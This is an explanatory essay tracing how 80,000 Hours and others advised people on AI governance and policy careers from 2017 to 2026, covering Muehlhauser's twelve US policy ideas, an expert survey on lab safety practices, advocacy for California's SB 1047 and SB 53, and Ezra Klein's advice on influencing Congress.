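He mainly wanted people to be in place for an "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions might be made. He guessed that, if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Someone who started a career in 2021 might therefore have had anywhere from four to nearly forty years to prepare. The apprenticeship that 80,000 Hours recommended would have taken up most of the time if they had only four.

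Muehlhauser warned that several people, including him, had tried to clarify the strategy and made little progress. One commenter suspected that the work was neglected and not especially hard. They had seen good forecasting, but almost no one listing plausible goals, planning for different scenarios or running tabletop exercises, as governments routinely do.

### Ideas kept in private documents

The shortage of policy ideas was partly a shortage of *published* ones. One database's initial list, compiled between mid-2022 and early 2023, contained 443 policy ideas for reducing AI risk, which varied greatly in quality and feasibility. The ideas came from private Google Docs and correspondence as well as public reports, so a newcomer outside the network could not have seen or criticised many of them.

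Open Philanthropy also funded Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which was meant to find out which goals people favoured. It went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. An intermediate goal here is more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but less specific than a particular project. In global health, for example, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would count. Respondents rated how they would feel about funding for each of 53 such goals. They also described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of transformative AI safely, and estimated when it would arrive and how great the danger was.

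The think tank's researchers announced the survey on the Forum in March 2023 (MichaelA and MaxRa 2023), but at first shared even the summary of results only with people who asked for it. They approved every request, usually within a day. In July they opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because their view of the risks and benefits of sharing had changed, and partly because they had apparently reached the limit on how many people could have individual access.

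### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (17 April 2023), Muehlhauser quoted his 2021 remark about how hard it was to choose goals, wrote that much had changed, and listed policies he tentatively favoured. He was writing for himself, not for Open Philanthropy, and disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, an AI company, without pay or shares.

Several of the ideas depend on controlling chips. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips in one place, and chips are physical objects that a government can count. Muehlhauser wanted the United States to track the most powerful chips and require a licence for anyone who brought large numbers of them together, so that officials would know who could train a dangerous model. He also wanted chips to have security features that could verify compliance with the rules, limit how the chips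 were used, or shut them down remotely in an emergency. Manufacturers could add some of these features to existing chips through software updates, but features built into the hardware would be harder to tamper with.

A second licence would cover developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The government would then know which developers had to meet stricter security and testing rules, including evaluation by an independent auditor. Muehlhauser thought that the security rules would be hard to apply without licences, and that the whole system could fail if developers could train models on undeclared chips. Because the proposals depended on each other, a campaigner could not push for the most popular one and leave the others for later.

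Incident reporting could work more easily without the other proposals. AI developers would have to report certain accidents and near misses, as airlines do, and a regulator could keep many of the reports confidential. The regulator would learn where the dangers were without having to decide beforehand which models to permit. Muehlhauser also wanted clearer liability for harm caused by AI systems. This could conflict with incident reporting, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason not to report its accidents. Confidentiality would reduce this problem, depending on whether courts could obtain the reports.

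In 2017, Flynn had not even known in which direction liability or antitrust law should change. Muehlhauser now proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competing developers could work together on safety and security. But he warned that public funding for safety research, which Flynn had considered one of the few robust recommendations, could speed up AI's capabilities more than its safety if the government defined the research too loosely.

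He deliberately left out other ideas. He had not yet seen a proposal for a new global institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but he now weakly expected them to do more harm than good. He wrote that more analysis could change his mind again.

Muehlhauser cautioned that none of the ideas on the list had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might turn out to be harmful, and that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked one out in enough detail to put into effect immediately. He wrote that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone", and that he was publishing it because many people had asked him for ideas. He also invited people with useful skills, networks or money to help develop the proposals or advocate for them, whereas in 2021 he had mostly advised people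 to prepare.

### Cowen's objections and requests for detail

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the ideas in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He could accept some of them if officials applied them liberally, but he thought security features on chips would amount to a "complete surveillance society" and drive computing underground. He opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm. He complained that the fears behind the list had never been modelled, and asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many regulations but did not propose ending the subsidies that speed up AI.

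Muehlhauser's doubts about subsidies partly answer the last point, although he did not call for ending existing ones. The objection to chip controls is harder to dismiss. The controls could monitor a few enormous data centres or ordinary computers, depending on the threshold and on what the chips report. Muehlhauser's one-paragraph description does not give enough detail on either to settle the question, though a drafted bill could narrow the dispute.

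Other readers commented on Lizka (2023), *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One had just been complaining about the lack of good concrete proposals and was delighted to see some. This reader wanted a long post on each idea so that people with different perspectives could criticise it, and wondered whether a handshake agreement between a few companies might achieve almost as much as a law. Another asked whether Open Philanthropy would publish its reasoning, and a third set up prediction markets on whether the United States would adopt each idea by 2028.

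By then, part of the problem was sorting through existing policy ideas. The Forum copy linked to *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*. Its compiler was still adding to it that July and considered international agreements particularly important and neglected.

### What 51 experts agreed on

Nine days after Muehlhauser published his list, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI began surveying experts on what AI companies should do to be safe. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which Garfinkel co-authored, reports the results. The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and elsewhere, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Respondents rated 50 statements, each beginning with some version of "AGI labs should", from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

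On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Ninety-eight percent supported each of seven practices, including assessing risks before releasing a model, testing for dangerous capabilities, and commissioning outside audits. A majority agreed with every statement except one, that companies should notify each other before deploying powerful models.

Four of the statements are close enough to Muehlhauser's ideas to compare.

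| Muehlhauser's idea | Nearest statement in the survey | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, partly by an independent auditor | Commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 1.8 |
| Incident reporting | Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other companies | 1.7 |
| Strict information security | Build up to security as good as an intelligence agency's, or better | 1.4 |
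| Licences for frontier models | Register very large training runs with a state actor | 1.1 |

Registration was the least popular of the four, though it is much milder than licensing, because a government can refuse a licence. Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents were unsure which part of the state would keep the register. The survey had no questions on chip tracking, chip security features, or changes to liability and antitrust law, so it could not show whether experts supported those parts of Muehlhauser's list.

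Even the high ratings are hard to translate into policy. A person can agree that companies should commission audits and still oppose a law requiring them. The statements also did not specify how companies should carry out each practice, or whether they should start immediately or wait until they were close to building artificial general intelligence. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that this vagueness probably raised agreement, but considered it an advantage because they wanted to find practices with broad support that others could then make concrete.

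The survey's main weakness is its choice of experts. The researchers invited people with a record in the safety and governance of very advanced AI, and acknowledged a likely bias towards experts they knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and two, including Muehlhauser, came from Open Philanthropy. Engineers from aviation or nuclear power, who have long experience of safety rules, were largely missing. The low response rate matters less. The seven most popular practices each had 98% agreement, or 50 of the 51 respondents, so a majority of those invited would still have supported them even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed.

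The survey is therefore good evidence that people already in the field agreed on some basic precautions, but not of what other experts, legislators or the public would accept. It also doesn't independently confirm Muehlhauser's list, since he was a respondent.

### How much of the case for waiting was left

By mid-2023, campaigners had proposals specific enough to explain to a member of Congress, including audits, incident reports and security standards. That June, 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* cited a list of ideas as a sign that parts of the field might be reaching agreement.

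The main thing missing was detail. To turn "license frontier models" into law, somebody has to define a frontier model, choose an agency, decide what an applicant must prove, and set a penalty for training without permission. These choices can determine whether a licence prevents a disaster or merely protects the largest companies from competition. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during their survey, participants listed basic gaps, such as the lack of agreed criteria for auditing a model or testing it for dangerous capabilities. Without such criteria, a legislature could still require an audit, but the auditor would not know what counted as passing.

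This supports the 2021 advice on skills more than its advice on timing. Someone who had spent a few years studying law or machine learning, or working for a congressional committee, could help with this sort of drafting. But people learn a lot about a proposal by showing it to officials and opponents, so it made less sense to wait until after this training to engage with any specific proposals.

The ideas also differed in how much harm a mistake could do. Congress could start with a narrow incident-reporting requirement, then widen or repeal it fairly easily. A licensing system creates an agency and companies with an interest in keeping the system, and security features in chips last as long as the chips do. Flynn's worry about lock-in was still a good reason to be careful with licences and hardware, but not to delay incident reporting.

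The published evidence also did not show that the deeper strategic disagreements of 2021 had been resolved. Muehlhauser explained little of his reasoning, and public interest in AI had risen sharply since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He may have grown more confident in the ideas, or he may have decided that tentative ideas were better than none once policymakers were ready to act. Open Philanthropy later moved on to particular bills. Berger and Oehlsen list California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, among the proposals they find valuable, although they write that experts still disagree about how different policies would affect the risks.

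## The June 2023 career review: advocacy as one of six kinds of work

80,000 Hours published a full career review of AI governance in June 2023 and revised it in August 2024. Cody Fenwick wrote the review and later read it aloud for the podcast as *AI governance and policy (Article)* (Fenwick, 2024). A shortened version that 80,000 Hours posted on the Effective Altruism Forum is the best guide to what readers saw in 2023, because it still describes the field as it stood that summer.

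Fenwick began with the surge of public interest in AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, more people wanted governments to regulate such systems. Public discussion of a possible catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI also became more common, and Fenwick thought this might create an opportunity for policies to prevent one.

80,000 Hours' *What recent events mean for AI governance career paths* (2023), originally a newsletter sent that August, described signs of such an opening. Senator Richard Blumenthal had warned a hearing about AI escaping control or creating pandemic viruses, and had called for some kind of regulatory agency. The White House had persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. None of this was law, and 80,000 Hours warned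 that good policy was far from guaranteed.

80,000 Hours looks for neglected problems, so this attention could have been a reason to recommend AI policy less. Under its framework, if five times as many people work on a problem, one more person adds a fifth as much to the total effort, in proportional terms. For that person to be as useful as before, the problem has to become five times as solvable (about 1.4 points on 80,000 Hours' scale). 80,000 Hours gave no numbers, but argued that policymakers' new openness made many interventions more tractable and that the attention might not go to the most important risks. A fivefold gain is plausible, since in 2017 the field had very few proposals and governments showed little interest in long-term risks.

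### Six aims, including a slowdown

80,000 Hours gave six possible aims for work on AI governance:

- stop anyone from deploying an AI system that poses a direct threat of catastrophe;
- keep AI from worsening other catastrophic risks, such as those from nuclear weapons and biotechnology;
- bring AI into society and the economy with limited harm and to everyone's advantage;
- reduce the risk of an arms race between countries or between companies;
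- give the leading developers reasons to cooperate and to care about safety;
- slow down the development and deployment of new systems if progress is likely to outrun people's ability to keep them safe and under control.

The 2021 profile had already covered sharing the benefits, military competition and cooperation on safety. Blocking dangerous systems and slowing development are more confrontational aims, because they require stopping a company from doing something it expects to profit from. If the company won't stop voluntarily, people outside it have to push for a law or pressure the company into stopping. These aims therefore give advocates more to do than the 2021 aims did.

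The slowdown was conditional on safety falling behind, but Fenwick didn't specify who should decide that it was, or on what evidence, so companies wouldn't know when to stop. Flynn had left a similar gap in 2017, when he told people to wait for a clear strategic picture without saying how campaigners would know when to start.

### Government, research and industry

Brundage had divided the field into researchers, practitioners, advocates and recruiters. Fenwick dropped recruiters, split practitioners between government and industry, and added third-party auditing and international coordination. Fenwick didn't rank the six kinds of work, but described government work in the most detail. 80,000 Hours expected the US federal government to matter most, because it has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain.

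80,000 Hours described several ways to build a career in government. Someone can join at a low level and work their way up. They can also move in and out of government while becoming an expert on AI, which makes it harder to gain seniority, though expertise sometimes matters more than seniority. A few people go straight into a post where they can act immediately, such as the leadership of an important commission, but 80,000 Hours advised against planning a career around this.

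80,000 Hours warned researchers that, according to several experts, much of the work on AI governance might prove useless. It urged them to ask experienced officials and technical experts what would help. It suggested that newcomers test themselves by writing responses to existing papers and sending them to people in the field. It considered a month or a little more of this reasonable, but advised against continuing much longer without funding or very encouraging feedback. In 2017 Beckstead had allowed up to about three months. The shorter limit makes sense for a field with more employers, where someone working alone may miss more opportunities.

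Established professors could switch to AI governance and use their position as a platform. Beginners needed a better reason to enter academia, such as a particular mentor who would help them work on an important question. 80,000 Hours was less keen on starting a general academic career in the hope of doing something relevant later.

People in industry could influence policy from a company's board, its management or its policy team. A policy team might persuade colleagues to tighten information security or let outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Fenwick hoped companies would cooperate on safety but expected this to take a lot of work because of their huge commercial incentives to build more powerful systems. In a separate review the same month, 80,000 Hours discussed whether to take such jobs.

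### Auditors and diplomats

Auditors check that companies follow the rules, and in June 2023 few rules applied to AI companies. 80,000 Hours knew of few jobs in auditing, but thought it might become a critical part of regulation because governments often lack the expertise to do it themselves. Its main example was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before their release. Both companies had volunteered for the tests. Fenwick thought that the law might one day require such tests and that auditors might also examine developers' computing power, security and training data.

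The centre's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic had redacted much of the result. That autumn, Muehlhauser told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist", including organisations to evaluate models, investigate incidents and verify companies' safety claims. Many such projects could attract philanthropic money, but too few people were willing to build them. Fenwick was right to expect a need for auditors, but the profession was still small three years later.

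International work gave readers outside the United States more options. 80,000 Hours thought it generally less valuable than US government work, but made a major exception for cooperation with China. American officials might learn from British regulation, and European rules might influence companies elsewhere, as the EU's data protection law had. A country with no leading AI company could still fund safety research, make developers liable for harm, or help ease tensions between the United States and China. Fenwick expected AI treaties eventually, and named the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as the most prominent international body working on AI policy so far.

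### Advocacy before there was a movement

80,000 Hours defined advocacy and lobbying as trying to influence governments and AI companies from the outside. It knew of few openings, because there was not yet a large public movement to regulate AI or otherwise reduce its risks. It still suggested that readers start building career capital and testing their fit for advocacy, because it expected AI to affect more people's lives, the public to become more aware of the dangers, and policymakers to have strong incentives to respond. Flynn had made the same argument for preparing early for policy work in general.

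Brundage had also counted advocacy among the main roles, so the review's new reasoning about advocacy was a bigger change than its separate heading. Fenwick agreed with Brundage that proposals were scarce, but attributed the lack of advocacy jobs to the lack of a movement and didn't tell advocates to wait for researchers.

Fenwick listed five further benefits of advocacy. Advocates can publicise researchers' promising ideas that others have overlooked. They can make a policymaker's job easier by showing that the public supports a measure. They can explain complicated ideas to officials, journalists and the public, and put these groups in touch with researchers. They can press companies to be more careful. And they can change public attitudes to discourage individuals from acting irresponsibly, such as by spreading powerful open-source models. Only the first benefit clearly depends on research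 already done. The open-source example is contentious, since many people think open models keep a few companies from gaining too much power.

An advocate also had to choose between working with AI companies and opposing them. 80,000 Hours thought companies might understand the technology, its dangers and the safest way forward far better than anyone else. If they were inclined to support good regulation, lobbying for one of them or for the industry could be a good option. But if companies had too much at stake to support rules that were good for everyone else, it would be better to join or start an independent, donor-funded group that could oppose their commercial interests.

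To illustrate the problem, Fenwick wrote that slowing or halting the development of more powerful models might at some point be best from an impartial point of view. Somebody with strong ties to the developers could find it hard to reach that conclusion, let alone campaign for it. Fenwick also suggested that a balance of industry lobbyists and outsiders might get the best results, and left the choice to the reader.

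80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a separate career review online by June 2026, describes a later advocacy campaign in California. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Advocacy groups, including Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, helped get it through the legislature against fierce industry opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a panel, which recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Within about three months, Wiener and the groups had a placeholder for a new bill, SB 53. To keep it from failing, they limited it to the largest companies and removed a requirement for third-party audits. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

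Independent groups were clearly useful here, because most of the industry would not have asked for either bill. But they won only after giving up the audits, and one developer, Anthropic, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The result fits Fenwick's guess that insiders and outsiders together might do best. 80,000 Hours chose the case to illustrate a career it recommends, so the case is weak evidence of how often advocacy succeeds. A bill may face a dozen points at which someone can kill it, and if it had an independent 90% chance of surviving each one, it would become law only about 28% of the time.

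Fenwick had also predicted that public concern would bring new allies, and it did. In 2025, child safety advocates, artists, state officials and AI safety groups together defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

### How advocacy can backfire

80,000 Hours warned that people's reactions to a message are hard to predict. Drawing attention to a problem can provoke a backlash. Some styles of rhetoric alienate people or polarise public opinion, and a campaigner who spreads mistaken claims can discredit other campaigners. Fenwick told readers to study the subject deeply before speaking about it in public and to consult others, particularly people they respected but might disagree with about tactics. That last piece of advice improves on Brundage's general suggestion to talk to experts, since like-minded experts can share the same mistake.

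Fenwick did not estimate how often campaigns backfire or compare that risk with the risk of keeping quiet. 80,000 Hours came closer to weighing the two risks in its later review of advocacy. It still warned that one badly run meeting with a legislator's staff could damage other groups' access or credibility, but added that too much caution can also do harm, such as by playing down a serious danger or missing an opportunity. It accepted that some advocates would seek compromises within existing politics while others would try to shift public opinion with bold messages. It ruled out lawbreaking and violence as immoral and ineffective.

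### Career capital first, still

The practical advice to beginners hardly changed. 80,000 Hours told people early in their careers to become excellent at something that suited them and build career capital they could use when an opportunity came, rather than aim for a specific job they thought would have a high impact. It recommended low-commitment tests, such as an internship, a course or a conversation with someone doing the job. It also suggested applying for many jobs, because readers would learn more about their qualifications from rejections than from guessing.

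Advocacy widened the range of useful experience. Journalists and activists had communication skills the field needed, and people who had campaigned for other important causes could pass on what they had learned. Readers could also work on political campaigns or run for office. Fenwick warned that party politics might polarise opinion about AI and would limit a person's influence when their party was out of power. Politicians would also need trustworthy advisers, since they had little time to study AI.

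Some people 80,000 Hours had advised went into policy hoping to have an impact and burned out. Promotion was slow, colleagues often had different values, and congressional staff had to cover many subjects besides AI. Fenwick didn't think leaving was a waste, because people would keep their contacts and skills.

The shortage of proposals also persisted. 80,000 Hours cited Muehlhauser's list and the survey by Schuett and colleagues, but wrote that there was "no roadmap". Few concrete, public proposals were ready for adoption, and it wanted researchers to treat developing more as a high priority. Readers could therefore start training as advocates before they knew what they would advocate.

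### From two warnings to a longer list of harms

In 2017 Brundage warned against encouraging an arms race and discrediting the field. 80,000 Hours kept both warnings in 2023. Fenwick told readers not to describe AI's risks in a way that increased tension between countries, and discussed the loss of credibility in the part on advocacy.

Most of the additions describe harm that people can do by getting what they want. They may win support for one policy at the expense of a better one, enact a policy that has the opposite of its intended effect, or set a precedent that somebody dangerous exploits later. They may also fund an AI project that turns out to be dangerous, or suppress technology that would have been extremely beneficial. Few people working on long-term policy in 2017 had enough power to make such mistakes.

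The review also added a warning about false reassurance, which is when people give the impression, even without meaning to, that the risks are under control or smaller than they are. Brundage's examples were of people who overstated AI's strategic advantages or its dangers, but cautious people can also give false reassurance. A company's policy team can do it by publishing a reassuring safety plan, and an advocate can do it by praising a weak law to stay on good terms with its sponsor.

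The two kinds of warning conflict, because speaking more strongly makes false reassurance less likely but polarisation more likely. Fenwick acknowledged that people in the field might never know clearly whether they were doing harm, and repeated the seven safeguards from the 2018 article on accidental harm. Those safeguards encourage care but don't help readers decide which mistake to worry about more.

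80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a career review from 2026, has a shorter list of dangers. It keeps false reassurance and the suppression of beneficial technology, and adds the danger of tying AI safety to one ideological camp, which would make it easier for opponents to dismiss. Its account of the opioid crisis suggests another danger, that rules suited to today's AI could fail as the technology changes. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally produced fentanyl. 80,000 Hours also notes that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report.

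### Governance overtakes technical safety, August 2024

80,000 Hours moved towards a new ranking in March 2024. *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* (2024) conceded that the organisation's enthusiasm for technical safety research sometimes gave people with technical backgrounds the impression that this was their main option. Experts in Washington had told 80,000 Hours that even a bachelor's degree in computer science could be highly sought after in policy jobs. Britain and the United States were setting up government institutes to work on AI safety, and the European Union would probably need staff to carry out its AI Act.

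Five months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) announced that AI governance and policy had moved to first on its list of careers and technical safety research had dropped to second. Policy had also headed an earlier list of priority paths. 80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for the change, some about how much the world needed the work and others about how much a new person could now achieve.

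| Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI progress and competition are accelerating, so strategic decisions may be necessary to give safety researchers more time | Urgency |
| Industry is resisting policies to reduce risk, so more advocacy may be necessary | Urgency |
| Governance is necessary against other dangers besides misaligned AI, including catastrophic misuse and lasting totalitarianism | Urgency |
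| Even after a technical breakthrough, the world will probably need rules to make developers use it consistently | Urgency |
| There are many more jobs, and governments are readier to act | Opportunity |
| Technical experts can help design policy, for example on computing power or tests for dangerous capabilities | Opportunity |
| Policy staff inside AI organisations can influence how the technology develops | Opportunity |
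| Governance is less developed than technical safety research, which leaves more for newcomers to do | Opportunity |
| Many people with technical talent are already choosing governance | Neither directly: it is evidence of what others believe |

The opportunities had changed more than the underlying need. Brundage had already made much the same argument about technical breakthroughs in 2017, and had worried about competition, but he had nowhere to send people. 80,000 Hours could by August 2024 point to international summits, export controls on AI hardware, an executive order by President Biden and the EU's AI Act. It also wrote that the field now had "lots of concrete ideas", 14 months after Fenwick had found few proposals ready for adoption. Its examples, all still under debate, included liability law, security standards and a requirement for "safety cases", structured arguments that a model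 is safe enough to deploy.

Several of the reasons are weaker as grounds for ranking governance above technical research. Faster progress makes both kinds of work more urgent. The growth in governance jobs would need to be compared with the growth in technical jobs, and 80,000 Hours gave figures for neither. Technical people moved into governance partly because of advice like its own in March, and their move made governance less neglected. The most persuasive reason is the range of dangers, since alignment research does little to stop a government from using an obedient AI system for repression. 80,000 Hours thought risks other than misalignment might account for most of the bad outcomes, but called this highly uncertain.

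Industry resistance leaves more for advocates to do but lowers their chance of success. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 the same week, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. Governments' readiness to act was also less secure than it looked, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The change affected 80,000 Hours' general emphasis more than its advice to any one reader. It still considered technical research extremely valuable and "easily" the best option for many people suited to it. It also said the boundary between technical research and policy work was blurry. Somebody who designs tests for dangerous capabilities might belong to either field.

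### Where the two paths stood in 2026

By June 2026, 80,000 Hours no longer numbered its recommendations. Its *Top career paths* marked six careers as a "key bottleneck", including technical governance, which applies technical expertise to policy. Technical safety research, AI policy research, US government work and advocacy were not marked. One part of governance therefore ranked above technical safety research, and the other parts were level with it. The site's menu that month still listed the general review of AI governance first and technical safety research second, but menu order is weak evidence of a ranking.

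Separate reviews were also replacing the general one. 80,000 Hours rated US government work "recommended" and advocacy the weaker "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit. Although AI safety leaders in a survey it cited had named advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, the job market was small. Growing organisations wanted people who already had political, legal or media experience, so they could struggle to fill posts that most beginners had no chance of getting.

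80,000 Hours suggested that beginners spend about a year in a job such as legislative staffing, public relations or advocacy for another cause. In 2021 it had told newcomers to AI policy to spend their first few years learning. It still thought starting in government could keep more options open, because moving from government to advocacy is usually easier than the reverse. One expert it consulted wanted less emphasis on long papers: "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." 80,000 Hours declined to say exactly which policies advocates should support, noting that experts disagreed and that well-intentioned policies could backfire.

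Wiblin was more enthusiastic that autumn, writing on the 80,000 Hours blog that being "a pain in the ass" to AI companies was a legitimate and underrated career. He wanted investigators to expose misconduct, experts to brief journalists and politicians, campaigners to direct public anger, and staff inside the companies to object openly. He argued that such pressure had achieved a lot for the little effort people had put into it.

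After the November elections, Wiblin thought Congress could quickly pass some measures that both parties already liked, such as whistleblower protections. He expected a serious slowdown to require another shock. The outcome would then depend on which proposals were ready, so he wanted people to work through several in the meantime. One would let companies use a model internally only if it had finished training at least six months earlier, and another would make them use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers.

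## The July 2023 revision of the US government article

80,000 Hours revised its 2019 article on careers in the US government a month after Fenwick's career review came out. Its *Topic archive* lists the article under Bowerman's name and gives July 2023 as the last update. The revision dates from between 21 July, when President Biden made remarks that the new text quotes, and 31 July, when 80,000 Hours released an audio version with the new headings.

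### What changed

The summary that 80,000 Hours posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019 and the extract on Giving Compass preserve enough of the first edition to compare several passages directly.

| Subject | January 2019 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy work concerns | AI's "long-term effects" | AI's long-term effects and "potentially catastrophic risks" |
| Openings | "room for hundreds of people" | "potentially room for hundreds of people" |
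| Work on the most relevant areas of policy | Jobs "may one day allow" it | Jobs "may allow" it |
| Odds of achieving little | "a chance" | "a significant chance" |
| Best long-term US posts, for non-Americans | They "won't be open to you" | They "may be much harder for you to get" |
| Governments' engagement with long-term risks | Little evidence of it | Sentence removed |
| Leading AI companies | DeepMind and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others |
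| China | Readers could become China specialists with a focus on AI | US–China relations may be particularly important |

Dropping "one day" was the smallest of these edits and perhaps the most revealing. In 2019 readers were preparing for work that hardly existed. By 2023 some of it did exist, and 80,000 Hours thought the important work was closer. But it had also become more cautious about how many people the field could absorb and how likely each was to achieve anything.

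80,000 Hours had worried about human extinction long before 2019, so putting catastrophic risk in the opening sentence changed the article's presentation more than the organisation's beliefs. The phrase was probably less off-putting to officials by July 2023, because a senator had just warned a hearing about AI escaping control.

Readers could easily infer too much from the deletion of the sentence on governments. 80,000 Hours kept the sentence before it, which explains that governments tend to invest less in long-term, speculative problems. The revised article also has a passage on why too few people in government were thinking about catastrophic risks. In other words, governments had started to pay attention but were still short of people.

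Other apparent changes are harder to date. The current article lists the government's approach to AI safety as one of three areas especially worth working on. Its examples include standards and evaluations for AI models and "a potential licensing regime". Neither 2019 extract covers that list. The licensing example could be older, but it fits 2023 well, because Muehlhauser had proposed licences for frontier models that April and the same part of the article opens with a quotation from a June 2023 speech by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

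The 2019 article began with a section called "The problem to solve" and had a late section of questions for further investigation. The revised edition drops the open questions and begins with the aims of AI policy, which it copies from Fenwick's review, including a possible slowdown of AI development. 80,000 Hours also told readers to expect new national and international AI agencies, and suggested that a future regulator might become highly influential. The closest thing to such a regulator in its November 2025 guide is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models but doesn't license them.

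### What stayed the same

The revision kept much of the argument. The summary still begins with the government's likely role in AI and the danger of a race in which developers neglect safety, in almost the same words as in 2019. The main sections on reasons to enter government, arguments against it, ways in, avoiding harm and personal fit all stayed in place. The claim about hundreds of people also remained, with its added "potentially".

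The revision kept some outdated material. A footnote on whether an AI disaster might come sooner than the worst of climate change gives experts' median estimate for the automation of all human jobs as 122 years away. That figure probably came from the 2019 edition. It would give readers who accepted it little reason to hurry, which is at odds with the revision's deletion of "one day".

The warnings about harm don't match Fenwick's either. The revised article doesn't mention false reassurance, which Fenwick had added to the list a month earlier, though it refers readers to a longer article on avoiding harm.

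### Career capital closer to AI

One piece of practical advice seems new, because it mentions growing interest in AI, which suggests it was written in 2023. The article says that people aiming at AI policy needn't work on AI at first, and could do graduate study or take an unrelated job at the Department of Defense to gain experience. It adds that, because interest in AI has grown, "it may be advantageous" to build career capital that directly involves AI or emerging technology.

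80,000 Hours didn't spell out its reasoning, but other parts of the article suggest some reasons. Decisions about existing AI could shape how governments treat more advanced systems, so someone working on current issues might influence later ones too. They could also earn trust before the harder negotiations begin. And an official with two years' experience of AI is an easier choice for a new AI post than one with two years in military logistics.

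People who specialise early become useful sooner but have less flexibility. General experience of government keeps its value if attention moves elsewhere, which was one of the attractions of the path in 2019. Specialising early makes more sense the sooner one expects the important decisions to be made, and the revised article gives no view on when that will be.

### Ezra Klein on what Washington needed

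80,000 Hours aired blunter advice in the same ten days. Wiblin interviewed Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist and Vox co-founder who had spent 14 years in Washington, for an episode released on 24 July, according to Podchaser's *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023).

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Klein predicted that Congress would do little about AI until something went wrong, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous scam. Legislators would then turn to whatever ideas were already available. Wiblin asked whether people should therefore hold ambitious proposals in reserve. Klein wanted critics to test the proposals in detail, and others to have access to them afterwards. His criticism was fair, because the field still kept many of its policy ideas in private documents.

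Klein thought a proposal had to be good and also come from a source that legislators trusted and preferably knew. On most issues, he said, about seven people end up mattering, because other members of Congress follow them. Someone who wants to influence a law has to find out who those people are and whom they listen to. That is why think tanks hold panels that nobody attends and publish reports that hardly anyone reads. A report with only seven readers is a success if five of them are congressional staff working on the issue.

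Klein thought people worried about AI were neglecting this. He had friends who feared human extinction but hadn't read Schumer's speech on AI and didn't know who Ted Lieu, a congressman working on the subject, was. Policymakers were getting much of their information from the heads of AI companies. Schumer was about to hold a series of forums to educate senators, and Klein said that anyone this frightened should be trying to get their best speakers into those forums.

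Wiblin thought enough people were now concerned for the effort to shift from raising awareness to working out concrete ideas. Klein partly agreed, but he had seen many issues where there seemed to be a consensus for action and nothing happened for years. Publicity can make an issue more polarised and a law less likely. Klein also inferred from Schumer's speech that the majority leader was more afraid of stifling innovation than of moving too fast.

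To slow AI down, he advised demanding that companies meet some standard before releasing a product, rather than asking for a slowdown. He thought campaigners could win such a demand and that it would slow companies down anyway. His example was a rule requiring companies to be able to explain how their systems reach their outputs, which none of them could do. Another option was to hold developers liable for harms they should reasonably have foreseen. Courts already treat other products this way, and would blame a microwave's maker if the microwave exploded when a child pressed all the buttons, but not if somebody used it as a club.

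Klein was less sure about two popular ideas in the field, licensing and audits. Licensing looks sensible if you think of advanced AI as a weapon, but people who think of it as a consumer product may see a way to protect Google and Microsoft from smaller rivals. Klein could imagine members of Congress growing uneasy about that as a bill went through. Audits seemed good in principle, but auditors didn't yet understand the models well enough, so a company might use a clean report as cover. He favoured large public spending on safety research. Muehlhauser had worried that such money would speed up AI's capabilities, and Klein replied that Congress routinely specifies the purpose of research in the law that funds it. That helps only if the law defines the purpose tightly, which was Muehlhauser's point.

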